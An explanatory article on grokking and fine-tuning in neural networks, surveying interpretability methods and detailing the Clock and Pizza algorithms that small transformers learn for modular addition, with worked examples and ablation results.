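# Interpreting grokking and fine-tuning in neural networks: what mechanistic studies have found

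## Grokking, fine-tuning and the tools used to look inside networks

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly and then, after much more training, starts to solve examples it was not trained on. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained network on new data or for a new objective. In both cases, researchers can compare the same network before and after its behaviour changes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain such behaviour by the computation inside the network.

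A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Researchers leave some examples out of training. Accuracy on these examples, called test accuracy, indicates whether the network has learned a rule or only memorized the training answers.

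### The first report of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "grokking" in the OpenAI paper *Grokking*. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one researcher forgot to stop a training run before leaving for a vacation and came back to a network that had generalized. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined the word for a deep kind of understanding.

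The tasks were small tables of operations, many of them in modular arithmetic. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 5 = 1 modulo 12. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Power and colleagues trained networks on some of the equations in a table and tested them on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so a network could learn about 8 only from the equations containing its symbol.

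In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible equations. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed close to chance, about 1%, until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on the test equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have had good reason to conclude that the network had only memorized the training set.

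The delay before generalization depends on the amount of training data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the network needed 1,000 to 10,000 steps to fit the training set. When it trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose nearly together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the training budget even with 95% of the table.

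Of the training choices the team compared, weight decay helped most. It shrinks all weights slightly towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if its size keeps reducing the loss. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the alternatives. Networks can still generalize without it, and the team left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalization can begin.

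Later work suggested that grokking is both more widespread and more fragile than it had seemed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks on a toy task with strings of 1s and 0s. With too little weight decay, a network memorized the training data but never generalized. More weight decay produced grokking, still more made training and test loss fall together, and too much prevented any learning.

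Grokking is harder to study in large language models because they are trained on most of their text only a few times, and their training has no clean split into training and test examples. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, addressed this by tracking when a model had been exposed to particular phrases, and observed delayed generalization on five grammatical phenomena. They call this an analogue of grokking rather than grokking itself, which seems right. Grokking is still clearest in small arithmetic networks, where researchers can check every possible input.

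### Fine-tuning and the question it shares with grokking

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, a network that has already learned abilities through training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If the base model's weights are Φ₀, the tuned model's weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that meant 175 billion numbers for each new task.

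A cheaper method came from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can change in the matrix's output. B starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model. A square matrix 12,288 entries wide has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one addition to it has only 24,576 trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, and that LoRA could cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 while matching or beating full fine-tuning in quality.

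LoRA is useful for interpretability because BA is a compact and complete record of how training changed the weights. However, it does not show what the network now computes that it did not compute before. Grokking and fine-tuning both pose this problem of finding the internal change behind a change in behaviour. A grokking network's test accuracy might rise suddenly because an algorithm has just formed, or because one that had been developing for a long time has started to improve accuracy. A fine-tuned model might have acquired a new ability, started using an old one more, or learned superficial new behaviour while keeping all its old abilities.

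Test scores cannot separate these possibilities, so one has to examine the parts of the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways.

### The parts of a transformer

Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the same kind of network that underlies today's language models. A transformer takes its input as tokens: words or pieces of words in a language model, numbers and signs in an arithmetic network. For every token it has an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the input. Leaving out some details, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*,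 write the update at layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where h is the running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, a is the output of attention and f the output of the MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head scores the current position and the earlier ones for relevance, averages their transformed vectors using those scores as weights, and adds the result to the current position. In a network that adds two numbers, attention can bring information about both numbers together at one position.

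The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are its neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the MLP could only scale and add its inputs.

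After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each possible output. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A network that does addition modulo 97 produces 97 logits, one for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit.

### Waves and the Fourier transform

Networks that have learned modular arithmetic tend to contain waves. In a 24-neuron network trained on addition modulo 67, Pearce and colleagues saw the weights of each neuron cycle between high and low values several times as the input number went from 0 to 66. A wave over the inputs 0 to P − 1 has the form

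cos(2πkx/P + φ)

The frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes over the range, and the phase φ shifts the wave left or right. When k is a whole number, the wave has the same value at x and x + P, so it wraps around as modular arithmetic does.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of such waves. Suppose a neuron's activity on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 5, 2, 1 and 2. The same list is

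2.5 + 2 cos(2πx/4) + 0.5 cos(4πx/4)

At x = 0 both cosines equal 1 and the sum is 5. At x = 2 they equal −1 and 1, and the sum is 1. Rewriting a table as a sum of waves keeps all of its information, so the rewriting doesn't explain anything by itself. It becomes informative when a few waves account for almost all of the table, because a table of unrelated answers would normally need many.

Researchers usually measure "almost everything" by the fraction of variance explained. Without its smallest wave, the formula in the example misses each of the four values by 0.5, and the squared misses add up to 1. The squared distances of the original values from their average, 2.5, add up to 9. The shorter formula therefore leaves 1/9 of the variance unexplained and explains the other 89%. Researchers use the same calculation to measure how well a proposed formula fits embeddings, neurons and logits.

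### Finding a pattern

In language models there is rarely a formula to fit, so researchers look for information instead. Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. If the classifier does well, the activity contains information about the property. This conclusion needs a control, because a flexible probe can memorize its training data. One control, which Belinkov (2021) credits to Hewitt and Liang in *Probing Classifiers*, is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does.

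Probing requires the researcher to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. They respond to the difficulty that a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that translates an activity vector h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Its training minimizes

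‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction D(z). The second penalizes the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry is a "feature", and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. These names are guesses. Barez and colleagues list two known failures of the method: some features are duplicated, and some vary with the random seed. A crosscoder extends the idea to several layers or models at once.

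All of this only describes what a network contains, which can include information that plays no part in its output. Belinkov reports that probes could recover a property of sentences from models whose training task gave them no reason to represent it. Five years later, *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats the warning that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. The same caution applies to periodic structure. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found such structure throughout a network that adds modulo 113, but they called it "suggestive evidence" and went on to intervene on the network.

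### Testing whether the network uses it

The crudest way to intervene on a network is ablation, which means overwriting a component's activity with zeros or its average value and checking whether performance drops. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mildly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning in the network. With either value, a drop in performance doesn't show what the component does. If ablating a component spoils the completion of "The Colosseum is in", that component may handle landmarks or English in general.

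Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activity with the saved version. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Both prompts have the same language and sentence form, so those cannot explain the shift.

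A null result is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason to doubt this. If an answer requires two components and both are disrupted, copying healthy activity into one restores nothing, even though that component matters. Disrupting either one in a healthy run does break the answer. If either component is enough by itself, disrupting one has no effect, but restoring one has a large effect. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient and disrupting it tests whether it is necessary, so neither test can replace the other.

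Real language models do contain backup components of this kind. Some attention heads do little until a researcher ablates another head, and then they perform its function. They usually compensate only partly (one study estimated about 70% of the lost effect), so ablation still detects the original head but understates its importance.

A steering vector is added to a model's activity to change its behaviour. To make one for refusal, a researcher averages the model's activity over prompts it refuses and subtracts the average over prompts it answers. The researcher then adds a multiple of this difference to the model's activity during later runs. If refusals become more common, the vector has a causal influence on refusing. This is limited evidence of how the model normally refuses, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or affect refusal by a different route.

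A full mechanistic claim is usually about a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given computation. In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers check that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and that the circuit still reproduces the behaviour when they overwrite everything outside it. Few circuits pass both checks cleanly while staying small. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

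## A transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 by rotating around circles

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. It is the best-known grokked network whose algorithm researchers have worked out. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Its input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it produces its answer at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,800.

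The team trained the network with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent with built-in weight decay. They set the weight decay to 1, a hundred times the usual default, and ran 40,000 steps, each using all the training pairs. The network fitted the training pairs early and reached nearly 100% test accuracy after about 10,000 steps. Its final test loss was 0.00000024, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99.9999% for the right answer.

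### The algorithm

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with 0 at angle zero. Adding b to a then means starting at a's angle and rotating by b's angle. If the sum exceeds 112, the rotation reaches or passes angle zero, so the wrap-around of modular arithmetic needs no extra step.

Neighbouring numbers don't have to be neighbours on the circle. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k of the 113 positions, an angle of

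wₖ = 2πk/113

The network stores the position of a on this circle as two coordinates, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and does the same for b. It never has the angles themselves, so it can't simply add them. It has to get the coordinates of the sum from the coordinates of the inputs, and trigonometry supplies the formulas:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

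Every candidate answer c also has a position on the circle. The network scores each candidate by how closely its position matches that of the sum:

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network does the whole calculation at five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. The logit for c is therefore approximately

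Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and αₖ is the weight of each.

Most of this is easy for a neural network. An embedding table can hold any numbers for each token, including sines and cosines. In the scoring step, cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants for each c, so a single matrix can do the scoring. The middle step is harder because it multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. A matrix alone can't do that, so the products have to come from the attention heads or the ReLU neurons.

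Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave it its now common name, the Clock algorithm, because people do the same thing when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

### Adding 4 and 5 modulo 7

The whole calculation fits on a page if the modulus is 7. The right answer to 4 + 5 is then 2. At frequency 1, each number is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, further round the circle than the one before. That puts 4 at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434), and 5 at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas for the sum give

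cosine: (−0.901)(−0.223) − (−0.434)(−0.975) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sine: (−0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.097 + 0.878 = 0.975

The point (−0.223, 0.975) lies at 102.9°, or two steps of 51.4°, which is the position of 2. Comparing the point with every candidate's position gives 2 a score of 1. The next highest scores are 0.623 each, for its neighbours 1 and 3.

The answer is right, but the margin is small. Repeating the calculation at frequencies 2 and 3 gives 2 the maximum score again, while the other candidates change places:

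| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With three frequencies the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The wrong answers tie exactly because 1, 2 and 3 are all the distinct frequencies that exist modulo 7. (Frequency 4 produces the same cosines as frequency 3, and so on.)

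There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and a single one separates the right answer from wrong ones much less well than in the small example. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer sits 8 × 14 = 112 positions further round, one short of a full circle, and scores 0.998. The same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, which rules it out. A candidate 16 away scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but about −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

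The margin matters because softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as its closest rival, a network using one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, while a network using these five would only have to multiply them by 2. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it strongly favors combining several frequencies.

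### How attention multiplies

At the equals sign, each attention head divides its attention among the three tokens. On average it gives the equals sign itself only 0.1–0.4%, and Nanda and colleagues could remove even that without any effect on performance. In practice, then, a head gives some weight A to the first number and the remaining 1 − A to the second. In all four heads, A closely follows

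A ≈ 0.5 + α(cos(wₖa) − cos(wₖb)) + β(sin(wₖa) − sin(wₖb))

with a single frequency k for each head and two constants, α and β. This formula explains 98–99% of the variance in the attention weights.

The head then multiplies A by a vector that depends on a, multiplies 1 − A by the corresponding vector for b, and adds the two. These multiplications are where the products can come from. Take the simplest case, in which β is zero and the vectors contain just cos(wₖa) and cos(wₖb). The head's output is

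A cos(wₖa) + (1 − A) cos(wₖb) = ½(cos(wₖa) + cos(wₖb)) + α(cos(wₖa) − cos(wₖb))²

Expanding the square gives, among other things, −2α cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb), which is one of the products that the algorithm needs.

Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have attention patterns at frequency 42, but with opposite signs. Their vectors are almost identical, so the patterns cancel and the heads together just pass on the waves of a and b at all five key frequencies. The team guesses that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying them. If that is right, the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come mostly from the ReLU neurons.

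### Waves in the weights and activity

The first sign of the algorithm was that the network uses only a few of the 56 possible frequencies. Six are noticeably present in the embedding table, and the later parts of the network use five of those. As functions of a and b, the logits could contain up to 12,769 different two-dimensional waves, but only 20 have a significant size. These are the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies. Many different algorithms could use periodic functions, so this sparsity isn't enough to show that the network uses the Clock algorithm.

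The weights after the neurons give more specific evidence. Ignoring a small direct contribution that bypasses the neurons, a single matrix maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank could be as high as 113, but Nanda and colleagues found that it is about 10. A cosine and a sine over the candidates c for each key frequency are enough to reproduce the matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

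This makes a sharp prediction about the neurons. Each of the ten waves over c has a matching direction in the neurons' activity, and if the network uses the Clock algorithm, the activity along that direction should be a multiple of cos(wₖ(a + b)) or sin(wₖ(a + b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the measured activity was mainly

44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b)

The two coefficients are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the expression would depend only on a + b, by the formula for the cosine of a sum. Their difference of 1.0 leaves a remainder of 0.5 cos(w₁₄(a − b)), which is small next to the main term of 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a + b)). In each of the ten directions, the predicted wave alone explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

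The team also fitted the final formula directly to the logits. With only five adjustable weights, it explained 95% of the variance across all 113³ (about 1.44 million) logits, one for every combination of a, b and c.

Most individual neurons follow the same pattern. For 433 of the 512 (84.6%), sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, together with their products, explain more than 85% of the variance in activity. These neurons form five groups, one for each key frequency, and each group affects the logits only through waves of its own frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group contribute only cos(w₁₄c) and sin(w₁₄c) to the logits. In effect, the network runs five copies of the algorithm in parallel and adds the results. The other 79 neurons do not fit this description well.

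### Removing and replacing parts

To check that the network relies on the Clock algorithm for its answers, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the test loss:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted waves | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b from the neurons | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
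| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions that lead from neurons to logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. Removing all 51 together lowered the loss by 70%, so their contribution to the logits is noise for this task.

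The study's most striking number, the 70% improvement, is easy to overstate because the loss was already so close to zero that the change only affects the seventh decimal place of a probability. The researchers disregarded changes of this size in the other direction. Removing the direct path around the neurons tripled or nearly quadrupled the loss, depending on the kind of ablation, but they set the path aside because accuracy stayed the same. That seems reasonable, but by the same standard the 70% improvement is weak evidence. Comparing the last two rows of the table gives much stronger evidence. It shows that the ten directions are enough for near-perfect performance and that nothing else in the neurons' activity can replace them.

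A version of the network that contains only the Clock algorithm has a lower loss than the original, so it does not compute exactly the same thing and improves on the network without fully explaining it. The formula misses 5% of the variance in the logits, which reflects real activity in the network.

### A stricter test of the same explanation

Each replacement experiment swapped one part of the network for the matching part of the explanation and left the rest unchanged. These experiments don't show whether the parts of the explanation work together. Small errors in one step might be harmless alone but grow when carried into the next step.

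Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out to test this. They treat an explanation as a short program whose steps correspond to stages of the network. For modular addition the program has three steps: compute the sines and cosines of the inputs, combine them into the sine and cosine of the sum, and score the candidates and choose the best. They then require agreement in four respects, which they call axioms:

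- Each step of the program, starting from the network's actual state, should produce the network's next state.
- The program, running from the original input, should match the network's state after every step.
- Replacing any one stage of the network with the matching step of the program should leave the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing all the stages up to any point with the program should also leave the final answer unchanged.

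For each requirement, Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε, the share of inputs on which it fails. They say the original study gave evidence similar to what the two requirements about single steps call for, but none for the two that let errors accumulate.

They showed why accumulated error matters using another small transformer, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. They deliberately corrupted 1% of the output of the first step in an explanation of that network. The single-step checks on the later steps didn't change, but the whole program's error, measured at its end, rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

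The explanation of modular addition passed all four checks with an ε of 0.000335. This ε is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and it matches zero failures on the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set. The cumulative replacement is the most informative part of this result. The program computed the sines and cosines of the sum and passed them to the network's final stage, which still chose the right answer every time. Agreement between the complete program and the complete network would have shown little, because any correct method of adding modulo 113 gives the same answers.

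The comparison of internal states is less reassuring because its result depends on when two states count as equal. The states are continuous numbers, which never match exactly, so the team had to choose a criterion. For the sines and cosines of the sum, they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε became 1, meaning the network and the program disagreed on essentially every input.

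The original measurements already implied something close to this failure. If a cosine wave explains 93–98% of the variance, the typical error is between about 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The state consists of ten such numbers, so it is very unlikely that all ten round to the right decimal. The network has approximate versions of the Clock algorithm's intermediate values, which are accurate enough for the final step to pick the right answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their looser definition of equality limits what the comparison can establish about the network's internal behaviour.

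### How ReLU neurons can multiply

Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave the MLP's neurons, but not how ReLU turns one into the other. This is the largest gap in the original account. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the MLP remained a black box even in this classic example.

It is at least possible for ReLU neurons to do the job. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a construction that starts from the sums C = cos(wa) + cos(wb) and S = sin(wa) + sin(wb). Their squares satisfy

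C² − S² = cos(2wa) + cos(2wb) + 2 cos(w(a + b))

The cosine of the sum appears on the right, and the two unwanted terms each depend on only one input, so the network can subtract them. It then has to compute squares, and eight ReLU neurons can approximate a square with connected straight-line segments, with an error of at most 1/49. The complete construction uses 36 neurons for each unit of the modulus, or 4,068 neurons for modulo 113. That is about eight times as many as the trained network has, so training presumably produced a method that needs fewer neurons.

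Studies of other trained networks suggest what it might be. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer ReLU networks without attention, mainly modulo 23. Each neuron responds to a wave over the inputs with some phase φ, and writes a wave over the candidate answers with phase 2φ. The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, which is also the case that their main proof covers. Its contribution to the logit of c is then

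(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² × cos(wc + 2φ)

Multiplying this out gives the term ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock algorithm's score and does not depend on φ. Most of the other terms do depend on φ. In the trained networks, the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread almost evenly around the circle, so these terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, and the sum gives a good answer even though each neuron alone gives a poor one.

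The cancellation isn't perfect. Two other terms without φ survive, and they boost the wrong answers c = 2a and c = 2b at half the strength of the right one. The right answer still scores highest, but because of these extra terms He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator function".

Yip and colleagues reached a similar explanation for ReLU itself, in transformers that add modulo 59. They found the same doubled phases and treated the sum over neurons as approximating an integral over all possible phases. In their main network, the sum differed from the exact integral by only 3–5%.

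Neither study settles the question for the modulo-113 network. The modulo-23 networks have no attention, and the modulo-59 networks have attention that gives both inputs a constant weight, so the neurons have to do all the multiplying. In Nanda and colleagues' modulo-113 network, two attention heads produce some of the products before the neurons act. How the neurons combine those products with their own is still unexplained.

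### Other runs and other settings

To check that their findings were not an accident of one training run, Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design but different random seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but with different key frequencies, and with three or four instead of five. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In each network, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, while removing all the others lowered the loss.

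They also varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the algorithm, but the formula fit some networks better than others. It explained 84–92% of the variance in the logits in two-layer networks, but 64% in a network that trained on 80% of the pairs and used only two frequencies.

Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. At a dropout rate of 20%, these networks used eight or nine frequencies, their embeddings were not sparse, and the formula explained 71–74% of the variance. They were also somewhat worse at the task, so they may have needed more training.

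*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 also works by adding angles. Each nonzero number can be written as a power of 3, and the angles represent the exponents, which add when the numbers are multiplied. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses the original addition algorithm as the reference when checking what networks compute after training with different learning rules.

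Even on modular addition, a modest change in architecture can produce a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a standard one-layer transformer that added modulo 59. When they held the attention weights constant, so that attention could no longer multiply, the trained network still placed its inputs on circles but combined them by a different method, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

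## The Clock and the Pizza: rival accounts of modular addition and attempts to unify them

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in a transformer with constant attention, which can only add the two input vectors together. They compared this network with one that had ordinary attention. Both trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59 and learned to add them perfectly.

### Adding with a midpoint

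A network that adds two points on a circle effectively has their midpoint, since the sum points in the same direction and is just twice as long. With w = 2πk/P for frequency k and modulus P, the midpoint's coordinates are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint is a point at half the angle of a + b, multiplied by the shared factor cos(w(a − b)/2). The factor only determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and on which side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one straight line through the centre. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name "Pizza".

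To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides never differ by more than about 0.17 and always have the same sign. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Applying the formula to the midpoint's coordinates gives the cosine of the full angle, and applying it again with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. It doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint is on, since doubling turns a difference of 180° into a full circle. The network then compares the result with each candidate c, as in the Clock algorithm, and the score is approximately

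|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs.

In the earlier example of 4 + 5 modulo 7, the two numbers are at 205.7° and 257.1° on the frequency-1 circle. Their midpoint is (−0.562, −0.704), which is at 231.4° and 0.901 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The absolute-value formula instead gives a point at about 100°, which is still closest to 2, since 1 and 3 are at 51.4° and 154.3°.

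### Why one circle is not enough

The factor shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. Four pairs of numbers add up to 2 modulo 7, and their factors are:

| Pair | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 0.901 | 0.623 | 0.223 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.623 | 0.223 | 0.901 |
| 3 + 6 | 0.223 | 0.901 | 0.623 |

At frequency 3, the points for 4 and 5 are 154.3° apart, so their midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores on that circle are only 22% of the Clock's. Summed over the three frequencies, the correct answer, 2, scores 1.75, and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.22. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer 3 and those wrong answers −0.5, a margin more than twice as large.

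The algorithm fails completely when two points are exactly opposite each other. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but modulo 59 the factor can still fall below 0.03. Different frequencies put different pairs opposite each other, so a network can compensate by using several circles.

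Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but one circle from the embeddings. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles kept, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention got every pair right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

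A logit's gradient with respect to an input vector is the direction in which a small change to that vector raises the logit fastest. The Clock algorithm multiplies a's coordinates by b's, so the gradient for a depends on b's coordinates, and the two gradients generally differ. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the vectors, so the two gradients are equal. Zhong and colleagues measured this "gradient symmetry" as the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, which was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. The high symmetry rules out the Clock in the constant-attention network, but it is weak evidence for the Pizza, because a network that starts by adding its input vectors has nearly symmetric gradients whatever it does next.

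The extra factor in the Pizza's score allows a more specific test. For the right answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1, so the logit should depend only on a − b. The team took the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided that average by the standard deviation among all pairs. This ratio, called "distance irrelevance", is 0 if the difference fully determines the logit and close to 1 if it has no influence. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

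They also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to all its logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas overlap, so the 75% is not partial support for the Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance even in an artificial table of pure Pizza scores.

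Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions to find where networks switch from one algorithm to the other. Their attention rate runs from 0, where the attention weights are constant, to 1, where the network has full attention. (Yip and colleagues reverse this scale.) Networks below a certain rate mostly had the Pizza's measurements, and networks above it mostly had the Clock's. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the MLP more than attention, since an attention weight is a single number at any width. At eight times the usual width, they eventually found a network with full attention that was a Pizza by both measures, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetry of 99.5%.

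This transition applies only to networks whose embeddings form circles. These were about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or curves in three dimensions, and the study does not explain their algorithms.

### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues checked that the neurons double the angle, but they did so by running every input through them. Yip and colleagues' integral explains how the neurons do it. Their main constant-attention network has 512 neurons and four key frequencies, so each frequency has more than a hundred neurons on average. A neuron with phase φ receives

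cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

and writes a wave over the candidate answers with the doubled phase 2φ. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the integral that the neurons approximate, over φ from −π to π, is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

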